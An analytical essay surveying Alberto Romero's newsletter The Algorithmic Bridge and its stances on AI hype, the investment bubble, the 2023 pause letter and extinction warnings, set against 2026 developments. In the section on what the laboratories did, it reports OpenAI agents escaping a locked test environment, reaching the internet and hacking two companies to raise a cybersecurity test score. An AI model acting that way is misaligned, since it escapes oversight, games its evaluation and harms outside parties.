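# The Algorithmic Bridge on AI hype and AI doom

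## The newsletter and its stated position

Alberto Romero, a writer in Madrid, has published The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, since June 2022. He spends much of it criticising AI companies for overstating what their products can do, and he distrusts people who are sure that AI will destroy humanity. But he has called the danger to humanity a valid concern, and has described AI, done well, as one of the best things people have ever attempted. He therefore doesn't fit very well with the critics who doubt both hype and doom, who often see less reason to fear AI because they think it is overrated.

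On the newsletter's description page, Alberto Romero introduces himself as a writer "who once tried to be an engineer". He wrote on the blogging site Medium for about a year and a half before moving to Substack. In his launch post, he said he started The Algorithmic Bridge because his friends and family knew little or nothing about AI, although it already shaped their search results, music and videos. He was writing for lay readers like them. The newsletter began as a side project, with about 700 email addresses brought over from Medium. By its first anniversary, in June 2023, it had 139 articles and almost 13,000 subscribers. A year later it had more than 26,000 subscribers, 1,140 of them paying, and Romero was working on it full-time. He now publishes long essays, news commentary on Mondays and how-to guides on Fridays.

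Romero takes no advertising, sponsorship or partnerships, and says this leaves him free to write what he thinks. That removes one obvious conflict of interest, but a writer who lives on subscriptions still needs attention, and excitement about AI brings attention. In a review of its first half-year, The Algorithmic Bridge (2022) reported that the article that had won the most new subscribers, about 800, was a compilation of rumours about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In the same review, Romero stood by his headline "BLOOM Is the Most Important AI Model of the Decade" on sociopolitical grounds, but conceded that BLOOM, an open language model, had not performed very well.

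Many posts are for paying subscribers, and the public can read only their openings, so outsiders cannot check parts of some of his arguments.

### Terms and dates

AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. The people who make these claims often profit from them. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. AI doom is the stronger view that advanced AI is *likely* to kill or permanently disempower humanity. "Doomer" is the informal and often hostile word for someone who holds that view. Researchers sometimes give their own estimate of the odds, called "p(doom)". When this habit came to wide public notice in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Someone whose estimate is 10% takes existential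 risk seriously but is not a doomer in the sense used here.

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that works on present harms, such as bias, surveillance, unpaid use of people's data and unaccountable companies. AI safety is the community that works on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Much of its work is on "alignment", or getting a system to pursue what people actually want.

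Romero mostly uses "scepticism" to mean doubt about what AI can do and about how the industry builds it. On the *AI risk skepticism* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the term covers doubt about arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. A person can easily be a sceptic in one sense and not in the other.

Much of the argument dates from spring 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear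 war.

### Judging each question separately

Romero began as a fairly severe critic of AI. In the launch post he called it "neither artificial nor intelligent". He described the systems as "dumb", good at finding patterns and at narrow tasks but with no understanding of the world, though he allowed that this might change. He held the people who build and deploy them entirely responsible for their effects. A few months later he wrote about the fears of Elon Musk, who had long warned that AI could end humanity. Summarizing that essay at the end of 2022, Romero said the fears were not wrong, but were not urgent enough to remain everyone's priority. He was already separating the question of whether a danger is real from whether it deserves priority, which people often confuse.

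He turned this habit into a general position in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*. The post is undated, but it was most likely published in 2023 or 2024, because it doesn't appear in the newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2022 or for January to mid-September 2025.

Romero finds it absurd to hold a single, unchanging stance on every aspect of AI, because it moves fast and unpredictably and could do a great deal of both good and harm. He opens with a list of splits in the field. Some people want pure research, while others want products. Some defend open source, while others find excuses to stay closed. Some would slow down, while others want progress at any cost. People who fear existential risk disagree with people he calls "enviably—even foolishly" optimistic, and those who put ethics first disagree with those who rank alignment above everything. He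 says anyone could sort OpenAI head Sam Altman, ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun into these groups by their public statements. On closer inspection, though, he says people hold beliefs that "shouldn't" go together, and he thinks they are right to do so.

He then offers himself as an example. He believes there is a "non-trivial probability" that AI will do more harm than good if development continues on its current course, and he is unsure whether the public sees an accurate picture of what AI achieves. He also believes that AI, done well, is among the best quests humanity has ever taken on.

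Romero argues that AI raises many questions and that one person's answers need not cluster. On a scale from zero, the view that AI is worthless or ruinous, to ten, the view that it will save the world, someone might sit near zero on whether companies describe their products honestly and near nine on what the technology could do for medicine. The average of those two numbers would be useless. Romero's position is therefore different from that of a moderate, who would answer five to every question. His own main judgements are compatible because he is gloomy about AI's current course and hopeful about AI done well.

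Claims this easy to combine don't commit Romero to much. "Non-trivial" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and he gives no date. Harm could also outweigh benefit without coming close to extinction. Many people who signed the pause letter could accept both of his judgements, as could many who run AI laboratories. The post explains well how Romero thinks people should form opinions about AI, but it gives little indication of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

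The questions of hype and doom are also less independent than the argument requires, because both depend partly on how capable AI will become. Someone who thinks progress is about to stall should discount both the companies' promises and the nearer catastrophes. Someone who agrees with the companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is imminent has to drop much of the hype charge and probably worry more. It is consistent to say that today's products are oversold and that later ones could be dangerous, as long as one holds the same view about the pace of progress in both arguments.

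Romero has also explicitly described himself as a moderate. In *4 Optimistic Takes on the Future of AI*, Romero (2023) placed himself "somewhere in the middle" between people who expect AI to bring inevitable ruin and enthusiasts such as Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who had predicted that researchers would learn to create beings far more intelligent than humans within a lifetime. He added that one can believe both that AI has deep flaws and that it has great virtues, which repeats his argument for separate judgements. I think most readers would find that this argument describes his writing better than "somewhere in the middle" does, although that phrase supports calling him a centrist.

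In *(M)ending the World*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge in spring 2023, Romero leaned towards the middle in a different way. He imagines a button with a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone. He complains that "AI optimists" and "AI doomers" talk as if those were the only outcomes, when the overwhelming majority of futures must lie somewhere between. He agrees with the blogger Freddie deBoer that the best bet is a world much like the present one. This argument depends on his stipulation that both chances are tiny, which someone who puts extinction at 20% would reject. He also says that nobody has any idea how either outcome would come about, but not knowing a probability is no evidence that it is small.

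His advice to experts in that essay is more convincing. He suspects that many of them overstate their beliefs in public because exaggeration influences policy, and he asks them to admit how little they can foresee. Romero recognizes that such caution has a drawback. In *10 Controversial Things I Believe About AI*, an undated piece in The Algorithmic Bridge, he writes that he tends to stay above a topic for fear of getting too close to any one view, and that a person who never settles on anything is only a witness to the world.

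### What changed later

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Misunderstood Role of AI Skeptics*, from spring 2025, Romero distinguishes people who reject any future built on technological progress from people who object to how the industry is pursuing one. He thinks readers can safely ignore the first group. He praises three people from the second: Melanie Mitchell, who studies whether "reasoning" models really reason; François Chollet, who argues that language models cope badly with problems unlike their training data; and Arvind Narayanan, who treats AI as a powerful but normal technology. None of them denies that AI is useful, so Romero finds the label "AI skeptic" misleading. He thinks optimists and sceptics can coexist because optimists are concerned with what the world could become and sceptics with the world as it is. That is a little too neat, because Chollet and the companies he criticises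 also disagree about a factual question, whether bigger language models will be enough.

At the end of that year, Romero turned from beliefs about AI to the motives of the people voicing them. In *19 Anti-Populist Takes on AI*, Romero (2025) calls existential risk "a valid philosophical concern", but it sounds to him like marketing when it comes from executives with reasons to hide the truth. He thinks they want regulation that would protect their eventual monopoly. He recommends assuming that warnings are self-serving, because outsiders can rarely tell which ones are sincere, and admits that this is unfair to researchers who speak in good faith. In the same list, he writes that regulation favours established firms that can afford compliance lawyers but that its absence favours scammers, and he doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

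This rule is hard to reconcile with the earlier call to judge each question separately. Whether a speaker gains from a warning doesn't settle whether it is true, and a monopolist can be right about a danger. Romero makes this distinction in his first sentence on the subject, then recommends a default that merges the two questions in practice. The default also discards information. The September 2026 alarm that Axios reported grew out of a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, and a reader who had learned to treat all such talk as marketing would have struggled to assess it.

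Six weeks after the list, on 13 February 2026, Romero (2026) wrote about the public's disagreement over AI in *Why Smart People Can't Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution*. An essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, "Something Big Is Happening", had drawn about 50 million views on X, and Eadicicco reported for CNN on how sharply opinion had split in response, in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. Romero argues that enthusiasts and sceptics are both "telling their truth", but that they are arguing in the same public forum about lives that have little in common.

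He explains this with a story about a magic wand. A friend swears that it can do your work. You try it on something you need, and it produces a mediocre document. The friend says you are using it wrong and should pay $20 a month for a better one. By now you think the wand is a stick, and Romero considers that a normal reaction from a normal person. Only the heaviest users, in his view, have had an experience that matches the hype. He lists what makes the difference:

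- the job, since AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, and a lawyer who has it draft briefs will think better of it than one who tests it on the subtlest point of a case;
- disposition, because some people try another approach after a failure and others stop;
- background, since people used to software expect to rephrase and retry;
- geography, because in San Francisco AI is everywhere, while in Madrid it is mostly something in the headlines;
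- identity, when people need to believe that the thing they love doing is safe from machines.

The last of these is partly an admission by Romero that, because writing is his trade, he used to produce arguments for why AI would never write well. He says he has since stopped caring whether it can.

His position has changed considerably since the launch post. In 2022 he told lay readers that AI was dumb. In 2026 he tells them that how good it seems depends heavily on who is using it, and he declines to say who is right. He has also softened towards his opponents. Although the sceptics he was ready to ignore in 2025 were ideologues, and the typical sceptic of 2026 is an unconvinced friend, he starts the later essay by refusing to assume that the other side is full of idiots. His view of existential risk has changed much less. In 2022 he considered it a real concern but not an urgent one, and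 in 2025 he considered it a valid concern raised by suspect messengers.

The wand metaphor explains some disagreements well. Two people who differ over whether a chatbot is worth paying for can both be right, because they have different work to do. The metaphor explains much less about disagreements over whether AI will displace most office workers or whether a future system could escape human control. The answers to those questions don't vary with the user, and personal experience with a chatbot can't settle them. Romero argues that asking sceptics what evidence would change their minds is the wrong approach because experience formed their views, but on these larger questions evidence is the only thing the two sides could share.

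## Criticism of inflated claims about AI

Romero has accused the AI industry of hype since at least 2023, but he doesn't always mean the same thing by it. Sometimes he means that AI can do less than people think, or that it will improve less than they expect. At other times he means that executives sell it dishonestly, or that companies are putting more money into it than they will ever get back. One of these charges can easily be true without the others. In Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, promoters sold a technology that worked, but many of their investors lost their money. An executive can also make a promise without believing it and still end up keeping it.

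### The posts of 2023

Romero (2023) began with the industry's vocabulary. *AI's Greatest Lie*, published in May 2023, argued that "artificial intelligence" is probably the least accurate name the field could have, and that this inaccuracy explains the name's success. He started from a Guardian essay by the left-wing writer Naomi Klein about "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot making things up. Klein asked why people didn't say "glitches" or "algorithmic junk", and answered that a word from human psychology lets the industry admit a fault while suggesting that it has nearly built a mind. She said the executives who promised that AI would cure poverty and climate change were the ones hallucinating. Romero liked this reversal, left her critique of capitalism for readers to judge, and admitted that he had also described AI in human terms.

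This is mainly a charge of misleading marketing. It works well as a point about language, but Romero traces the habit back some seventy years, long before companies sold chatbots, so the words alone can't show that today's executives are acting in bad faith. The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) gives a more recent example in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*. Until about 2022, he writes, people mostly called the things computers could already do "machine learning" and kept "AI" for the things they couldn't. Now "AI" covers spam filters, the most advanced models and systems that don't exist yet. He mentions a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and gave up email because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. Karpf thinks this confusion is useful to the industry, since a working spam filter makes predictions about superintelligence seem somewhat more credible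 when both are called AI.

In August 2023, *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap* (Romero, 2023) compared the excitement over generative AI with the excitement over LK-99, a material that might have carried electricity without resistance at room temperature. Romero thought such a material could disrupt the world more than generative AI, yet people were responding to it much more calmly. He concluded that both the response to AI and the predictions people built on it were out of proportion. He called ChatGPT's ability "undeniable", so he was objecting to exaggeration of future capabilities, not present ones.

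The comparison is weak because ChatGPT already worked and anyone could try it, while nobody had confirmed the LK-99 result. People had a good reason to stay calm about LK-99, and later tests showed that it wasn't a superconductor. Caution about an unconfirmed discovery is a poor guide to how excited people should be about a working product, although Romero said the episode would be instructive even if LK-99 came to nothing.

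That December, Romero (2023) criticized the AI builders' ultimate aims in *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*. He quoted the deep learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2012 told an audience to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" towards greater complexity. Sutton had said in 2023 that succession to AI was inevitable and need not be bad. Altman had written in 2015 that people might make superhuman machine intelligence "a descendent of humanity". Romero found them eerily optimistic about their own replacement and declared himself "team human".

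The quotations show that some prominent people welcome a successor to humanity. The religious reading is Romero's own, and it fits Altman least well, since in the same passage Altman says that the good outcome is "not the default case". The charge is also hard to reconcile with the accusation of bluffing, since people who think they are building a god believe their own claims about AI.

### The overselling series

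A year later, Romero said they were bluffing. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Guys Didn't Need to Sell AI So Hard*, the first part of a series he finished in November 2024, he listed what generative AI had failed to deliver after two years of promises. It had no killer app and had not raised productivity across the economy, and companies outside the technology sector were slow to adopt it. About 11 million of ChatGPT's 350 million users paid, or 3%, compared with Netflix's 280 million paying subscribers. Romero noted that his own newsletter had a higher share of paying readers.

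He blamed the marketing of AI more than the technology itself. He argued that once a company has called an invention revolutionary, it won't be enough for the invention to be great. He said he was one of the early adopters who found generative AI useful, and compared it to something between a staff and a cane.

More seriously, Romero accused the sellers of not believing their own story. He borrowed a distinction from the blogger Matt Yglesias between "believers", who think superintelligence is attainable and near, and "normalizers", who expect AI to resemble earlier inventions. He claimed that almost every decision-maker in Big Tech was secretly a normalizer, and named the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as well as Musk and Altman. He counted himself as a normalizer too. In a footnote, he limited the claim to what they expected within the decade.

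Romero gives very little evidence for this. His best evidence is that Altman sometimes describes AI modestly, as the innovation that would restore missing productivity growth, but talks differently to investors and policymakers. That is a fair reason to distrust Altman's speeches, but it doesn't show which version he believes, and Romero offers nothing comparable for the others. Musk is a particularly strange name on the list, given his warnings about AI. Eleven months earlier, Romero had also presented Altman as wanting to build humanity's descendant.

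The second part, *The World Runs on the Losers' Money*, also in The Algorithmic Bridge, addressed the charge about investment. Romero expected most AI startups to fail or sell themselves to larger companies, and many investors to lose everything. But he was cheerful about it, because "their loss builds our world". Canal, railway and internet investors had lost fortunes but left behind waterways, tracks and fibre, and AI investors would leave data centres, chips and models. However, chips age much faster than canals, so a long slump would waste more of what AI investors leave behind. Romero did answer a related objection from the software engineer Grady Booch, that the money would be better spent looking for more efficient designs. He replied that existing AI might help researchers find them, but conceded that this could be "delusional hope".

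In the same post he attacked the critics. He wrote that "anti-hype" should match hype in force but never exceed it, and he had no patience with people who called ChatGPT useless because it miscounted the letter R. Romero (2024) ended the series with *AI Will Bloom When the Grifters Leave*, where he wrote that the bubble would certainly pop and that public trust would decide how well AI did afterwards. He thought there were enough untapped uses to fill the news for ten years, even if a recession followed and research stopped completely.

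### "About to pop"

By August 2025, Romero was much less relaxed. *They Are Sacrificing the Economy on the Altar of a Machine God* (Romero, 2025) has the subtitle "The AI bubble is about to pop", but in the text he says only that he thinks there is a bubble. He admits that he chose a "bait title", though he criticizes other people for overselling.

He still held that bubbles grow around something valuable, and he agreed with Mills Baker, head of design at Substack, that some hype comes with having optimists who build things. But he feared that this bubble had grown too large for any pessimism to balance, and that the crash might leave too little to rebuild on.

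Romero's spending figures are better evidence of a bubble than his figures on market concentration. Ten companies, 2% of the S&P 500 index, accounted for almost 40% of its value, and the other 490 had reportedly had almost no earnings growth since 2022. That concentration is worrying, but Romero says a bubble requires valuations far beyond real economic value, and he observes that the ten companies' earnings seemed to be growing as fast as their value. The largest technology companies, however, had spent more than $100 billion on data centres and similar projects in three months, and that spending had yet to produce profits.

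He also cited a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He listed possible reasons: firms hadn't learned to use the models, new technology always takes time, the models were unreliable, or they weren't very useful. He said it didn't matter which was true, because people who hear that much hype expect results at once. But it matters a great deal to an investor, because the first two problems go away with time and the last two might not.

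### What fast progress settles

AI itself did not disappoint in 2026, contrary to what some readers may have concluded from these posts. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against what happened over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025, Todd had argued that AI might match humans generally by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious.

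He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd says AI solved one in September 2026.

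His "almost everyone" is a little too strong. In a separate survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI reported a median prediction of 40% on FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%, although the forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. AI Futures Project likewise concluded in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that this group was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. But nobody in either exercise found that AI had broadly fallen short, which is the evidence a critic would need to argue that people overrate AI's progress.

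Romero has a better argument about capability, which these scores don't refute. In April 2025, *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025) discussed Dean Valentine's complaint on the Zeropath blog that models were improving far more on tests than in real work. A year later, Romero cited research by Kapoor, Rabanser and Narayanan on 14 leading models released over 18 months, which found that capability had risen substantially while reliability had barely improved. Todd's account is consistent with this, since he reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far, though he had expected none by now. Romero no longer doubts what AI can do at its best. In a 2026 piece on mathematics, he placed AI between students and professors at the end of 2025 and wondered whether the following year would kill the subject or give it new life (The Algorithmic Bridge,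 2026).

We can learn less about honesty from fast progress, because honesty depends on what speakers believed and what evidence they had when they spoke. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. This makes Romero's picture of executives selling a fantasy much less plausible, though it doesn't show that any particular executive's claim was honest.

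Romero's later evidence on the industry's sincerity is mixed. In *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race* (January 2026), he thought the industry's tone had changed as scientists such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the lead. A few weeks later, in *Weekly Top Picks #114* (2026), he pointed to a gap between Amodei's words and his spending. Amodei gave roughly even odds of AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within one to three years, but wouldn't commit to $1 trillion of computing for 2027, because it could bankrupt the company if his forecast was off by a year. Romero called this both prudence and cognitive dissonance. Prudence seems enough to explain it, since even odds leave a large chance that such AI will arrive later.

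Fast progress also doesn't mean that investors will get their money back. AI could improve every month while competition pushed prices down, so that customers got the gains and the companies that built the data centres lost money. The canals and railways Romero cites were bubbles of this kind.

### The bubble in 2026

The AI bubble did not burst when predicted. *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming* (Romero, 2026) describes the closest it came, in early February 2026, when software companies lost about $830 billion in market value in little more than a week. But investors were selling those stocks because they feared that AI worked so well it would replace the companies' products. In the same days, they sold chip and data-centre stocks because they feared that Big Tech's planned $650 billion of spending wouldn't pay off. A Bank of America analyst called these beliefs "internally inconsistent",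 but Romero thought the market was behaving rationally.

Several people who had believed in the bubble then stopped believing in it. The journalist Derek Thompson had been "very certain" of it because spending seemed bound to exceed revenue, but he changed his mind after Anthropic and OpenAI released agents that could carry out complex projects alone. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) records a similar change of mind in March. Revenue growth was also strong evidence against a bubble. According to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026), sceptics had doubted Anthropic's plan to triple its revenue to more than $15 billion in 2026. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion by mid-February, had passed $30 billion by May and was around $65 billion in September, according to Todd. That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI was discussing new funding at a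 valuation of $1.2 trillion.

Plenty of people still expect a crash. *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Capital Economics, a research firm, predicted one for that year. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) covered a similar warning from the bank's economists in August. The market strategist Dhaval Joshi told Fortune (2026) that chipmakers' "astronomical margins" would fall once supply caught up with demand, and that the chip boom was already unwinding. In November the critic Ed Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium* that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is the same as being wrong. Being early doesn't make it wrong to say that a bubble exists, but Romero said it was "about to pop", which is a claim about timing, and after fifteen months that claim was wrong.

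He has since become less certain but has not publicly taken the forecast back. In *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money*, published in May, Romero (2026) predicted that things would end "really well or really badly". He showed how much of the boom was circular. Anthropic had promised to spend $330 billion with three cloud providers, while those providers and the chipmaker Nvidia had committed to invest tens of billions in Anthropic. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about half of the more than $2 trillion in future orders at the four largest cloud companies. Romero accepted that such deals were legal and could work out, but he doubted that anyone could be as confident as Amodei that the revenue would come in time.

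A prediction of either triumph or disaster is hard to prove wrong, but Romero did name a test, which was whether customers outside this loop keep paying. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026), he suspected that much of the money was "honeymoon revenue" from firms still trying the products out. Uber, for example, had capped employees' monthly AI spending at $1,500 after they used up the year's budget by April. He again compared AI to the railways, but noted that nobody had needed to ask whether trains worked.

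Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly so far. Its $330 billion of commitments equalled about ten years of revenue when Romero wrote in May, and about five years at September's rate. However, annualised revenue is only one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and most of these customers can leave quickly. The criticism of AI investment also depends on profits, which sales figures don't show.

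## The pause letter and the warnings of extinction

Responding to the pause letter in spring 2023, Romero also predicted that AI companies would carry on despite warnings of danger until something went badly wrong. That forecast has been more accurate than the one about the bubble, though not perfect.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for the six-month pause to start immediately and to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories included the deep learning pioneer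 Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

The pause letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. That rule would require developers to show that a system is safe, rather than critics to show that it is dangerous.

### Why Romero expected it to fail

Romero argues in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work* that the letter will fail, and that later attempts like it will too. He agrees with the letter's intention but "not completely with the premises", and he doesn't say which premises he rejects. He doesn't argue for or against signing it.

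He begins by arguing that people are bad at making predictions and even worse at acting on them when that means giving something up, as with climate change. He says people learn after the disaster, and compares this to a stone in the road that they may avoid the second time but will make sure to trip over once.

Romero cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous before, during and after building them, and the United States still dropped two on Japan. Three months later J. Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's scientific director, told his colleagues that the work had been inevitable. "They saw it coming but did it anyway," Romero writes, and he thinks AI companies are doing the same, but for the more ordinary motive of money. In his view, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accept that the risks are real but will change course only after a disaster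 for everyone.

Romero's claim that most physicists opposed the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is shaky. Thousands of scientists and engineers worked on it, and the best-known protest among them, a petition that the physicist Leo Szilard organised in July 1945, drew about 70 signatures. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Readers made this point in the comments on The Algorithmic Bridge, and some said the same about China and AI. Romero appears to have replied that China couldn't gain an edge in six months. That is a reasonable defence of a short pause, but it doesn't settle whether hubris or rivalry better explains why people go ahead with things they know are dangerous.

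The bomb is also evidence against the idea that people learn from the first disaster. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union built far more powerful weapons, and tens of thousands of them. If AI follows the same path, one disaster may not stop people from developing it further.

### Fearmongering and risk denialism

Romero then imagines people who want to go faster asking why anyone should stop for risks that are still imaginary. He replies that a risk is by definition something that hasn't happened yet, so saying that it hasn't happened is a very poor argument against precautions. He calls this argument "risk denialism", and he expects it to win anyway, because powerful people stay overconfident until something goes wrong.

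He also opposes fearmongering, which he considers bad for people's beliefs, for science and for argument. But he thinks it is unwise to dismiss a warning as fearmongering when it comes from people who have spent much of their careers working on the danger. He adds that they may be right that it is time to pause.

Romero is right about dangers that would arrive all at once, because the absence of harm from AI so far is little evidence about a system that nobody has built yet. But it is real evidence about harms that would build up gradually, and "denialism" is too harsh a word for noticing it.

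Romero is also a little unfair to the writer Daniel Jeffries, who had argued that developers make technology safer by releasing it and learning from what happens. Romero applies this argument to nuclear weapons, where it sounds terrible. But the approach has worked well for software and aircraft, where people survive most failures and can correct them. The dispute is about whether AI's failures will be like that, and Romero assumes they won't when he makes the nuclear comparison.

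Phil Tanny, one of Romero's regular readers, often asks whether any reasonable upside could justify one more risk to human survival. Romero answers no, because every upside is speculative. The risk of extinction was speculative as well, so he demands proof only of the benefits. He could defend this by saying that people can postpone AI's benefits but can't undo extinction. But postponing the benefits also harms people. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

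Romero shares the letter's intention and thinks that no known upside justifies the risk. That is a stance, though in another comment that appears to be his, he says he isn't taking one and is just making an observation about human nature.

### What the laboratories did

The letter failed, as Romero predicted. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company within months.

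According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that in July 2026 its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. This is very close to what Romero forecast, and a bit more encouraging, because nobody was hurt and he had thought the most stubborn people might need something comparable to Hiroshima to be persuaded.

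Anthropic fits the forecast less well. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the company's next model, which moves it from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident, and no credible concern about one, led to the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy him.

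Taken strictly, this contradicts Romero, because a company gave something up because of a prediction. But the OpenAI breach was still on Amodei's mind. In September, he had named it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down; the other was that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research. He also wrote that every leading company should act as if the breach had happened to it. So although Anthropic hadn't suffered this breach itself, it had just seen it happen to a competitor.

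The sacrifice was also small when measured by how long it postponed dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that in the group's model the pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose ground to its competitors without the world gaining much time.

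Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress he anticipates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, was unimpressed by the wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

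The pause letter asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months. More than three and a half years later, one company has announced a pause about a quarter that long. Romero was wrong that laboratories would reconsider only after a disaster, but so far he has been right that warnings alone won't persuade them to give up much.

People inside the companies mostly blame competition for this. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI down, saying that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. If they are right, Romero was too fatalistic in blaming human nature, because governments can reduce a rivalry with an agreement. Lifland thinks governments will have to do so. His group thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China allows.

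Amodei gives a different reason for the failure of 2023. He thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so nobody could have used the time well. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, and it resembles Jeffries's claim that developers learn safety from real systems. It is weaker against the letter as a whole, because the signatories had also asked for auditors, regulators and liability rules, which governments could have started work on without better models.

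### Hinton's fear

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to modern AI, left Google to warn about AI's dangers. Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, compared him to Einstein but thought that most people had misunderstood him. They had noticed how afraid Hinton was and how many experts agreed with him, but Romero wanted them to also ask how confident Hinton was that his fears would come true. Romero thought the answer was "not very". "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know," he wrote, arguing that nobody understands today's AI well enough to predict tomorrow's.

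This is useful advice for anyone reading the news, since headline writers rarely mention how sure a frightened expert is. But ignorance of a danger can justify as much caution as knowledge of it. Suppose one expert is certain that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, while another thinks it could be anything from zero to 20%, with every value equally likely. The second expert is less confident but has more reason to be careful, because their average estimate is 10%. Ignorance also calls for caution under the pause letter's rule about confidence. If nobody knows what to expect from a more powerful system, nobody can be confident that it will be safe, so by that rule nobody should build it yet.

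Ignorance can't justify every precaution, or people would have to guard against anything they could imagine. There has to be a plausible way for the disaster to happen, and the precaution has to do more good than harm. Hinton should be asked about both conditions, because his uncertainty doesn't establish either.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence extinction statement later that month. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter. The letter called on them to pause training for six months, whereas the statement committed them to no specific action. That fits Romero's view that the companies accept the risk as real and carry on.

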